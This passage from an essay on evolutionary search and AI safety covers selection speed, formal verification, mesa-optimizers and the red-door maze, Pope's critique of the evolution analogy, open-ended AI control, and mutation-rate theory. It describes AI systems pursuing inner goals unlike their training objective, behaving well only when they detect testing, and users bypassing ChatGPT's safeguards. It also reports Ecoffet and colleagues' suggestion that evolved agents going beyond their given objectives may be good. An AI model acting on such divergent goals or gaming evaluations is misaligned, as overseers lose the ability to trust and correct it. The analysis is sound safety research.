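where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage, here 0.03. For a population of 100,000, that comes to 768 generations. The logarithm comes from compound growth. While the mutation is rare, the number of bearers grows by about 3% a generation, so it takes roughly ln(N)/s generations to get from one bearer to a sizeable share of the population. Clearing out the last of the old version takes about as long again.

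Most beneficial mutations die out before they can spread. The first carrier may die childless by bad luck, and a mutation's chance of spreading is only about twice the reproductive advantage it gives, or 6% for a 3% advantage. Yudkowsky supposes a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million DNA bases, where a particular mutation might appear once in a hundred generations. With a 6% chance each time, the average wait for one that spreads is about 1,700 generations.

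Mutations that depend on each other spread even more slowly. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage only to individuals that also have mutation A. If only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice A has to become common before B can begin to spread, and a complex adaptation needs many such steps in a row. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can change several parts at once, design one part to fit another that doesn't exist yet, and learn from a single failed test.

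These formulas describe genes, which spread only as fast as their bearers reproduce. As Yudkowsky notes, nothing in nature can spot a promising gene and give it to everyone. An engineer can adopt an improvement at once. In the (1+1) algorithm, a copy that scores 3% better than its parent replaces it immediately and with certainty, provided the score is reliable, so the 768 generations become one and the 6% chance becomes 100%. A genetic algorithm that picks parents with a roulette wheel restores some of the delay, because a candidate that scores 3% better gets only about 3% more offspring. The engineer also chooses what to reward, whereas natural selection rewards only reproduction.

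One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that hundreds of rounds of testing for a 3% improvement may still be worth it if each round requires little enough computation. That argument holds for bit strings, but much less for AI systems when scoring a candidate means training a model.

Engineered selection does not automatically solve the problem of interdependent parts, as when random mutation failed to repair five bugs at once. In a reply to his readers, Yudkowsky judged that genetic algorithms could compete with people at adjusting a single shape to meet many criteria, and were acceptable at writing programs of a few dozen lines with a clear measure of success. He thought they were hopeless for anything larger. NASA's evolved antenna, a bent wire scored on a handful of measurements, fits the first of these descriptions almost exactly.

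AlphaEvolve has changed hundreds of lines of code, well beyond Yudkowsky's limit, but it did so by replacing random mutation with a language model that can make coordinated edits and learn from error messages. Yudkowsky credited those abilities to the programmer. His argument therefore applies only weakly to language-model evolution, but once a model is doing the designing, it is unclear how much selection contributes. Only comparisons with simpler search methods using the same amount of compute can settle that.

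### Proof instead of a score

An evolved system has a record of scoring well, which may be enough for a rule that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that good test scores are not enough for AI systems that could cause great harm, whether evolved or not. Testing cannot show that a system has no failures left to find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Tests are also weak evidence of how a system will behave in other conditions, and a capable system might behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

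Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to be able to calculate how likely a system is to fail before it goes into use, and they name three things this requires.

A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to guarantee that the system meets the specification, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure. One example is a service that makes DNA to order. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease, its specification would forbid sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and its verifier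 would have to establish that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

A specification sometimes doesn't need a world model if it concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, such as whether a list comes out sorted. But most of what people mean by safety concerns what happens after the program gives its output. Nobody can prove "never recommend a dose that harms the patient" from the program alone, because whether a dose does harm depends on how patients respond to it.

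The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose that a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system will then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for 10,000 steps is 99%. If ε is one in a thousand, it is less than 0.01%, and the proof gives almost no assurance. The advantage over testing is that the assumption is explicit, so a regulator can dispute it.

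They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no measurable assurance, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check. A standard set of tests is at level 2, as the benchmarks that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine would be. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

None of this requires a person to design the system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the system, and that a guarantee can hold even if nobody understands its inner workings. They would accept an evolved program if it came with a proof, and would require the same of a carefully designed one. Evolved code may be easier to verify than a neural network trained by gradient descent. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is two lines of arithmetic, whereas a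 large network has billions of weights.

#### Wrong specifications and trained networks

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this is a serious difficulty. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots and for the software in medical devices. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute for harm may match human judgment in ordinary cases but diverge from it once a powerful search optimises it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Evolutionary search has a long record of exploiting gaps between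 what is measured and what people intended.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend direct specification by arguing that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do. This applies to evolution too, since a fitness function is such a statement and can leave out just as much. But a safety specification is less demanding, because it only has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, while a fitness function has to rank all outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further, whereas an evolutionary algorithm with an open-ended score never reaches that point.

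A second reply is that developers can't specify the most capable systems directly. They choose a network's architecture, training data and objective, and then gradient descent sets the weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that nobody programs the individual parameters. For these systems, the practical choice is between kinds of search, and anyone who objects to evolving them but accepts gradient descent has already given up on direct specification.

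Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that verification also takes a great deal of specialised labour, even for simple properties of ordinary software. They hope AI systems will take over much of this work, and they expect early successes in narrow areas, such as a computer that provably refuses every login without the right credentials.

#### Search with a proof at the end

These replies suggest a compromise in which a search proposes programs and only those formally proved to meet their specification are accepted. This relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code written by a person can check a proof, so people would have to trust only that checker and the specification, not the search, the language model that wrote the program, or the program itself.

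*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists one version of this, verifiable program synthesis, as a research direction. The aim is to turn part of what a neural network has learned into formally verified code. Only some of the network's abilities would survive the translation. The document compares this to a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but cannot write down how she recognises her mother's face. This loss is partly intended, because a system that can do less is easier to vouch for.

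AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, published in 2025, is a small working example of search followed by an exact check. A computer can add up the method's 48 pieces and compare the result with the target array, which has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers. If they match exactly, the method is correct for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices. This check is a short calculation rather than a proof in a formal logic, but it provides the same certainty, even though an evolved program full of random noise found the pieces.

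The example works because the specification is a single equation about numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule has no such specification, because what Google wants from it depends on which jobs users submit next month.

Requiring a proof can also make the search harder, because a pass-or-fail verdict gives a flat fitness landscape with a few isolated peaks. Some program synthesis methods reduce this problem by using the verifier to guide the search as well as to check its results. When a proof fails, the verifier may supply an input on which the program goes wrong, and a language model can use that input in its next edit like any other error message.

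### Human evolution as a warning

The third argument concerns a distinction that Hubinger and colleagues draw between what a process selects a system for and what the system itself pursues, if anything. Most systems pursue nothing. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, and it doesn't search for ways to do so. But a neural network might come to search, comparing possible plans and picking the ones that do best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the process that produced it the base optimizer.

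They write the relationship as two nested searches:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's weights and π_θ is its behaviour. The outer search picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the developers' objective, O_base, while the network picks its behaviour according to its own objective, O_mesa. Because the outer search scores only behaviour, a network with any internal objective that leads to the right behaviour in training will score as well as one with the intended objective.

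In one example, a developer trains an agent to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second agent will competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues' best-known illustration is human evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, including the copies carried by relatives. It produced brains that plan, but those brains don't aim at genetic fitness. People care about food, status, friendship and sex, which led to surviving children in our ancestors' environment. Hubinger and colleagues mention the decision not to have children as a possible case of people pursuing their own goals at the expense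 of genetic fitness. Contraception makes the conflict sharper because it separates sex from reproduction, the reason evolution favoured the desire for sex.

Evolution would have favored an aversion to pain and a desire for food over a direct desire for genetic fitness because they are easier to act on and to encode. Working out what promotes reproduction takes a lot of thought, while pain is immediate. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to reason that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also could not learn from experience that genes exist, so evolution would have had to build that knowledge into the brain. A desire for food is much simpler to encode because people can see and taste food.

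The comparison is central to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the economist Robin Hanson's summary, from *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they argue that knowing how a mind arose is little help in predicting what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. By the same reasoning, developers cannot predict what an AI system will want once it is far more powerful than it was in training.

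The comparison applies to gradient descent as much as to evolutionary algorithms. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour, though they also discuss differences between the two. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

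#### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, supplied the scrutiny in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). His main target is a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many fields at once, while the methods that kept them under control stop working. Supporters of this prediction point out that human civilisation took off in a very short time by evolutionary standards, although the brain had hardly changed. Pope thinks there is a specific explanation for this:

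1. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation.
2. Learning within a lifetime is far faster than evolution. If a brain makes just two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time it takes evolution to make one.
3. Culture allows people to pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.
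4. Progress therefore leapt ahead once culture opened this route, without any sudden improvement in how brains learn.

The figure of 100,000 is rough, because it treats an update in a brain and an update to a gene pool as equal amounts of learning. Pope thinks a brain probably learns more per update. Even if his figure were a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster than evolution, so the explanation doesn't depend on the exact number.

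Pope then argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning to draw on. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting each one. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. To repeat what happened in evolution, he says, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible idea even for someone who cares only about capability.

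He replies to the point about contraception that each brain starts learning afresh, from its own rewards and prediction errors, in the world it is born into. Ancient and modern people are therefore two separate training runs of nearly the same design on different data. The usual comparison instead treats people as systems that evolution trained on the savanna and then deployed in the modern world. If ancient and modern people behave differently, that doesn't show how a system that has finished training will behave when it meets something new.

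Pope accepts that progress could still be fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that makes them more capable. He thinks seeking out data is riskier, because repeated rounds of it could move a system away from human values, but he expects developers to be able to study both by experiment.

Pope's reply depends on which parts of AI correspond to which parts of biology, and people disagree about that. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to what a language model picks up from the text in its context window. On that view, a model's weights are like a genome, and a trained model learning from an unfamiliar conversation resembles a modern person with ancient drives more closely than Pope allows. Neither mapping is exact, since a language model's weights also hold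 much factual knowledge that no genome contains.

#### The premises that survive

Hubinger and colleagues' central premise still holds, because it doesn't depend on human evolution. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, a score based on behaviour will be the same for both. The mazes with red doors are enough to show this. But we can't infer from the premise how often training will produce the wrong goal, or how harmful the result would be. Pope expects that training a model to do something in one situation will usually make it do similar things in similar situations, which researchers can test.

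Natural selection still produced minds that do not aim at genetic fitness. Pope agrees, and calls the mismatch nearly total. He attributes it to optimisation at two separate levels, with evolution shaping the brain's reward system and the rewards then shaping the person. The human case shows that selection can produce a learner whose aims differ from the selection criterion. It gives no failure rate that can be applied to AI, and after Pope's objection it is weak evidence about how a finished system will behave in new conditions.

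Pope's reply is weaker for evolved AI systems than for ordinary training, though, because it rests largely on the observation that developers don't run an outer search over inner learners that each start from scratch. Clune's AI-generating algorithms would do that, and ASI-Evolve, which trains a new model to score each design, already does a limited version. Pope knew of such methods but thought them too inefficient to reach anything like evolution's imbalance between the inner and outer levels. He cites one method that used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner level than on the outer, and later work that performed about as well with almost none of the inner computing.

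People also still choose the data and the main measures of success in systems like ASI-Evolve and can stop a run at any time, whereas nobody had such control over natural selection. A search that also chose the objectives from which its candidates learn, and ran with little supervision, would be much more like the case that Pope dismissed as something no sane developer would build.

### Control and creativity

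*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) is one of the clearest papers on this problem. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, who want open-ended search to succeed, wrote it at Uber's AI laboratory.

They distinguish three things that can differ from one another. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn. In an ordinary search, the explicit incentives translate the ideal objective fairly directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, they are closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something valuable. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and intelligence appeared along the way. An experimenter who copies this approach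 sets the conditions but doesn't design the product, much like the regulator of an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues also use the example of birth control but draw a different lesson from it. If people had pursued only genetic fitness, they would have discarded art, justice, friendship and most of what makes life worth living as inefficient. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from people going beyond the incentives that produced them. They therefore suggest that it may sometimes be good for evolved agents to do the same, whereas most work on AI safety tries to hold a system to the objective people gave it.

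This is reassuring only from the agents' point of view. In the comparison, developers take the place of evolution, and people set aside the objective evolution selected them for. Whether humans would welcome evolved agents' values depends on how closely those values resemble ours. Ecoffet and colleagues list this as an open question, and add that agents might reason their way to the same moral judgments as people if there are objective moral truths, though philosophers disagree about whether there are.

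Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a long-running experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Those cases suggest that people can, at least when they choose the parents in every generation and can see the trait they are selecting. Attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems have often gone badly. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads failed to control it and did great damage to wildlife. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

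Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. They propose running experiments while the stakes are still low to find out how much control is possible. In one, researchers would start an open-ended search, split it into copies that are identical except for their random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they diverged widely, no choice of starting conditions could reliably steer the outcome. In another, the search would have to find good solutions of specified kinds without ever finding good solutions of forbidden kinds. Filtering the results afterwards would be easier but might not be enough, because a dangerous candidate may do harm while it is being evaluated.

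*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) discusses the same conflict and adds that constraints can go out of date. A rule that suited a system's early products may not work on later ones, so people would have to keep revising it for as long as the search ran. The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want have a similar problem. A proof about one program doesn't apply to its mutated offspring, so each new version would need its own proof, and the world model would have to cover any abilities that version had gained.

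## How the mutation rate sets the speed of search

The mutation rate determines how much a copy usually differs from its parent. A low rate makes small changes, which suit steady improvement. A high rate also makes the larger changes that can get a search out of a dead end, but it damages more of the copies. Theorists have worked out this trade-off for the (1+1) algorithm, which never accepts a copy worse than its parent. The usual advice is to flip one bit per copy on average, which is a rate of 1/n for a string of n bits. On some landscapes a rate of 5/n is about 60 times faster than 1/n, but on others a rate of 3/n makes the search practically endless.

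### Leaving a local optimum

Suppose the algorithm is stuck on a string that only one change would improve, and that this change flips k particular bits and leaves the rest alone. If each of the n bits flips independently with probability p, a copy makes exactly this change with probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The chance that the k required bits flip, p^k, grows with p, while the chance that the other n − k bits stay the same, (1 − p)^(n − k), shrinks. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of their product to zero gives k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), so the best rate is p = k/n, which makes the average number of flips equal to the number that the escape requires.

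Suppose a string has n = 100 bits, and escaping a local optimum requires flipping five specific bits while leaving the other 95 unchanged. At a mutation rate of 1/n, the probability is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁹⁵, and the expected wait is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ copies. At 5/n, the probability is 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁹⁵, and the wait falls to about 4.2 × 10⁸. The higher rate makes the five flips 3,125 times as likely, but it also cuts the chance that the other 95 bits stay unchanged from 38% to 0.8%, a factor of 50. Overall, the escape becomes about 62 times as likely. At one evaluation per second, it would take 13 years instead of about 820, so a well-chosen rate helps greatly, but a wide gap is still hard to cross.

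*Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) analyses "jump functions", where this wait accounts for nearly all the running time. On these functions, a string generally scores higher the more ones it has, and the string of all ones scores best. But strings with at least one zero and fewer than k zeros score very badly. The search therefore climbs until k zeros are left, then has to cross the gap by flipping all k of them in a single copy. In the 100-bit example, the paper's formula gives a climb of at most about 1,600 copies at a mutation rate of 1/n and 19,000 at 5/n. The higher rate slows the climb, but this hardly matters because crossing the gap takes hundreds of millions of copies.

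For long strings, a mutation rate of k/n crosses a gap of k bits faster than a rate of 1/n by a factor of about kᵏ/eᵏ⁻¹. That factor is only 1.5 for a gap of two bits, but 57 for five bits and more than a million for ten. A wrong rate also slows the search more when the gap is wide. If the gap is 20 bits, a rate twice as high as the best one takes about 460 times as long, and a rate half as high takes about 48 times as long. Someone who doesn't know the width of the gap is therefore unlikely to pick a good fixed rate.

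Belavkin, Channon and colleagues (2011), in *Theory and Practice of Optimal Mutation Rate Control in Hamming Spaces*, reached the same rule while studying DNA sequences. If a sequence of length l differs from the best one in n letters, a mutation rate of n/l is most likely to produce the best one in a single copy. They warn that the rule is exact only when the best sequence alone earns a reward. When partial progress is also rewarded, the rule can make the early search very slow. For instance, about half the bits of a random string are wrong, so the rule would flip each bit with probability 1/2, and the copy would be another random string.

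### The price on easier landscapes

During an ordinary climb, most improvements need only one particular bit to flip. This is the case k = 1, for which the best rate is 1/n. At a rate of c/n, a copy of a long string flips that bit and no other with probability about ce⁻ᶜ/n. Raising c makes the wanted flip proportionally more likely, but it exponentially reduces the chance that all the other bits stay unchanged.

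Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that the same trade-off governs every linear function. A linear function gives each bit a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the ones; counting ones is the simplest example. The expected time at rate c/n is

(eᶜ/c) n ln n,

apart from terms that matter less and less as n grows. The factor eᶜ/c is smallest at c = 1.

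| Average flips per copy (c) | eᶜ/c | Time compared with c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.30 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 6.70 | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 29.7 | 11 times |
| 10 | 2,203 | 810 times |

Small errors in the rate slow the search only a little, and flipping half as many bits as recommended slows it less than flipping three times as many. Witt also found that the search time stays polynomial, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds it, as long as c grows no faster than the logarithm of n, but not if c grows faster. This is because the chance of leaving the other bits alone is about e⁻ᶜ. With c = 2 ln n, that chance is 1/n², which is small but still a power of n.

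A larger population doesn't help on these functions. Witt proved that no algorithm that relies only on independent bit flips can beat the (1+1) algorithm at rate 1/n by more than lower-order terms.

LeadingOnes is an intermediate case. Its score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. From a score of i, a copy improves if it flips the first zero and keeps the i ones in front of it, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. Flips further along do no harm, because those bits don't count yet. Adding up the expected waits for all scores from 0 to n − 1, and halving the total because each bit is as likely to be a one as a zero when the search reaches it, gives

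[(1 − p)¹⁻ⁿ − (1 − p)] / 2p².

Böttcher, Doerr and Neumann published this result in 2010. According to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018), the best fixed rate is about 1.59/n, which takes around 0.77n² steps. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives 0.86n² steps for the standard rate of 1/n. For 100 bits, the best fixed rate takes about 7,700 steps, about 10% fewer than the 8,600 at the standard rate.

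A rate that changes during the run saves more steps. With a score of i, the probability p(1 − p)ⁱ is highest at p = 1/(i + 1), so the search should begin with very high rates and lower them as the score rises and mutations can undo more progress. This takes about 0.68n² steps, 21% fewer than with the standard rate, and no other rule based on the score does better.

The algorithm can also find these rates without being given them. *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules* (2019) analyses a version that raises the mutation rate when more than 1/e of copies (about 37%) are at least as good as their parent, and lowers it when fewer are. On LeadingOnes, a copy is at least as good as its parent if it keeps all i leading ones, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁱ. This probability is close to 1/e when p is 1/i, so the rule keeps the mutation rate close to its best value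 throughout, and the running time is again about 0.68n².

Changing the rate during the run gains much less on the other two kinds of landscape. When the (1+1) algorithm counts ones, it improves only the lower-order terms of the running time. Doerr and colleagues note that on jump functions, choosing the rate by score cannot do much better than the best fixed rate, because the algorithm spends nearly all its time at one score.

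A landscape can also combine a long climb with a gap. Kelley (2026), in *All Mutation Rates c/n for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, built one that has a path of anᵏ⁻¹ single-bit steps followed by a jump of k bits, where a is a constant that sets the length of the path. The expected time is

(a/c + 1/cᵏ) eᶜnᵏ,

again apart from lower-order terms. The path contributes a/c and favours c = 1, while the jump contributes 1/cᵏ and favours c = k. With k = 4 and a = 1/4, the best rate approaches 2/n. A longer path pulls it towards 1/n and a shorter one towards 4/n. By varying a and k, Kelley shows that every rate of the form c/n with c of at least 1 is as close as one likes to the best rate for some function.

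Kelley (2026), in *All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proves that any fixed mutation probability between 0 and 1 can be nearly optimal for some function, however long the string. At 1/2 the copies are completely random, and above 1/2 they look more like the parent's opposite than like the parent. The proof rules out a universal best rate, but it is hardly a reason to use such rates, because the functions in it take exponential time to optimize even at their best rate.

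### Drawing the rate at random

Because people rarely know how wide the gaps in a landscape are, Doerr and colleagues proposed drawing a new mutation rate for every copy. Their method picks a whole number *a* from 1 to *n*/2, with probability proportional to 1/*a*ᵝ, and then flips each bit with probability *a*/*n*. The exponent β must be greater than 1, and in their experiments lowering it below 1.5 brought no significant further gain.

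Mathematicians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because its large values are uncommon but not extremely rare. With 100 bits and β = 1.5, about 43% of copies use the standard rate of 1/n, 4% use 5/n and 1.4% use 10/n. About one copy in 70 flips exactly ten bits under the heavy-tailed method, compared with about one in 14 million at a fixed rate of 1/n.

Applied to the 100-bit example, the formulas give these expected waits.

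| Mutation rate | One particular bit flips alone | Five particular bits flip alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/n | 270 copies | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ copies |
| 5/n | 3,200 copies | 4.2 × 10⁸ copies |
| Heavy-tailed, β = 1.5 | 460 copies | 1.8 × 10⁹ copies |

The heavy-tailed method takes 1.7 times as long as the best fixed rate on the easy step and about four times as long on the hard one. But each fixed rate is much slower on the step that doesn't suit it, by a factor of 12 for 5/n and 62 for 1/n. The heavy-tailed method therefore makes sense when a search will need both kinds of step in an unknown proportion.

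Doerr and colleagues proved that, for a gap of any width k, their method is slower than the best rate for that gap by a factor that grows no faster than kᵝ⁻⁰·⁵, whereas a misjudged fixed rate is slower by a factor that is exponential in k. They also proved that no way of randomising the rate can keep the slowdown within a constant multiple of √k for every gap. At the best rate for a gap of k bits, a copy flips exactly k bits with a probability of roughly 0.4/√k. To stay within a constant multiple of √k of that, a method would have to flip exactly k bits with a probability of at least some constant times 1/k, for every k. This is impossible because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit as strings get longer, and the probabilities of flipping different numbers of bits cannot add up to more than 1.

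In their experiments, on strings of 20 to 150 bits with a gap of eight, the heavy-tailed method with β = 1.5 was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate at every length they tried. They also analysed problems not designed around a gap, including vertex cover, where the goal is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network. Suppose the network has a small group of m nodes and a large group of n − m, and every node in one group is linked to every node in the other. The small group is the answer, but the search sometimes settles on the large one and then has to exchange one group for the other in a single copy. At a rate of 1/n, this takes at least on the order of mnᵐ⁻¹ steps. The heavy-tailed method occasionally uses a rate near 1/2, at which a copy picks up the whole small group with probability 1/2ᵐ, so it needs at most on the order of nᵝ2ᵐ steps if m is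 at most n/3. With m = 10 and n = 100, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 10⁶ steps instead of 10¹⁹.

Doerr and colleagues acknowledge earlier doubts about heavy tails. Studies of search over real numbers had suggested that large jumps help only if they stay within a few dimensions that contain the good solutions, because a long jump in a random direction nearly always misses. Doerr and colleagues also said in 2017 that the method still needed testing on real applications.

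Another approach is to flip more bits only after a search has gone a long time without improving. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines this with heavy-tailed mutation. The combination can beat either method alone when several better strings lie at the same distance across a gap.

### When a steady climb goes backwards

A high mutation rate wastes copies and can also make the algorithm accept harmful ones. If the score is the string's value as a binary number, the algorithm will accept 10000000 (128) as a replacement for 01111111 (127), losing seven ones to gain one. On a linear function such damage is temporary, as Witt's result implies. Here the first bit is worth more than all the others together, so the algorithm keeps it once it is right and can go on to repair the rest.

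The damage can become permanent if the set of bits that matter most keeps changing. Theorists study this with strictly monotone functions, on which changing any 0 to a 1 always raises the score. These functions have no local optima, and a search that flips exactly one random bit at a time solves all of them in O(n log n) steps. But *Optimizing Monotone Functions Can Be Difficult* (Doerr, Jansen and colleagues, 2010) proved that if the (1+1) algorithm flips more than 33 bits per copy on average, it almost always needs exponential time on some of them.

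The safe limit turned out to be much lower. Lengler and Steger (2016), in *Drift Analysis and Evolutionary Algorithms Revisited*, gave a simpler construction on which the algorithm fails when c is 2.2 or higher. Lengler (2018), in *A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions*, calls these functions HotTopic and puts their threshold at about 2.13.

A HotTopic function works in levels. At each level, a random subset of the bits is "hot". Each hot bit set to 1 adds n points to the score, and every other bit set to 1 adds one point. When enough hot bits are set to 1, the search moves up a level, which adds n² points, and a new random subset becomes hot. Changing a 0 to a 1 always raises the score, so the function is strictly monotone.

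At any level, the algorithm accepts a copy that gains more 1s than it loses among the hot bits, whatever happens to the rest of the string. Near the optimum, nearly all the other bits are already correct, so flipping them usually does damage. If c is below 1, an accepted copy repairs at least one bit and spoils fewer than one on average, so the search makes progress. Lengler and Steger use this argument to show that the search is fast at such rates on every strictly monotone function. When c is above 2.13, the other bits can go wrong faster than the search repairs the hot ones. When some of those other bits then become hot, the search has at least as much to repair as before.

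Lengler simulated this with strings of 10,000 bits, a quarter of them hot at any time, and ran each setting 20 times. With c = 0.9, an average of 99.09% of the bits were right after 100,000 copies and 99.98% after 200,000. With c = 4, the average was 85.08% after 100,000 copies and 84.77% after 500,000. Every run at the lower rate reached the top level, 100, within 100,000 copies, while no run at the higher rate got past level 73.

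The (1+1) algorithm is elitist, so its score never fell during these runs, but elitism protects only what the score currently rewards. Lengler also found that keeping a larger population or making more copies per round does not change the threshold if the algorithm uses only mutation. With crossover and a large enough population, the search is fast on HotTopic functions at any c.

Hedging with power-law mutation can also fail on these functions. Lengler proved that it takes exponential time on some HotTopic functions for every exponent between 1 and 2, including the 1.5 from Doerr and colleagues' experiments. Close to the optimum, the rare copies that gain a hot bit have often flipped many bits at once, and those copies do the most damage elsewhere. Raising the rate when progress stalls may fail for a similar reason. Almost every copy fails near the optimum, so the algorithm may raise its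 rate when a lower one is safer.

Lengler and Steger designed these landscapes to be hard, and their theorem doesn't show how common they are in practice. But the mechanism needs only a score that depends mainly on one part of a candidate at a time, with that part changing repeatedly. An engineer who repeatedly changes which tests count most would create some of the same conditions.

### The error threshold

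A standard genetic algorithm without elitism never settles on the best string, but keeps finding it and losing it. Rudolph proved this in 1994, and Foxabbott (2026) describes the proof in *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)*. Whether the string can persist for long between losses depends on the mutation rate. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that this rate has a critical value, called the error threshold.

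Suppose the best string is still rare in a large population and leaves s offspring per generation on average, while the typical string leaves one. An offspring is an exact copy with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The best string therefore has s(1 − p)ⁿ exact copies in the next generation on average, and it can spread only if

s(1 − p)ⁿ > 1.

If each copy of a string leaves fewer than one exact copy on average, the string dies out even when nothing in the population scores higher. When each of the string's n positions mutates with probability c/n and each copy has s offspring on average, the string survives only if approximately s > eᶜ, or c < ln s.

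In tournament selection, for example, the algorithm chooses each parent by drawing two strings at random and taking the better one. The best string wins every tournament it enters, so while it is rare it leaves two offspring on average. If each of its 100 bits flips with probability p, an average of 2(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ offspring are exact copies. This average equals 1 when p is about 0.0069, or 0.69 flips per copy. The standard rate of 1/n is too high, because the best string then leaves only 2 × 0.366 = 0.73 exact copies on average.

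We can calculate the collapse in a large population by ignoring the tiny chance that mutation recreates the best string from another. If the best string makes up a share x of the population, it wins 2x − x² of the tournaments. Its share then settles at 2 − 1/(1 − p)ⁿ, which is 78% at 0.2 flips per copy, 35% at 0.5 and 17% at 0.6, and reaches zero at 0.69.

Stronger selection raises the mutation rate at which the best string is lost. With tournaments of three strings, the best one leaves an average of 3 × 0.366 = 1.10 exact copies at the standard rate, so it survives. The best rate for crossing a five-bit gap is 5/n, and at that rate the string would need about 169 offspring per generation to survive. An elitist algorithm can use that rate because it always keeps its best string.

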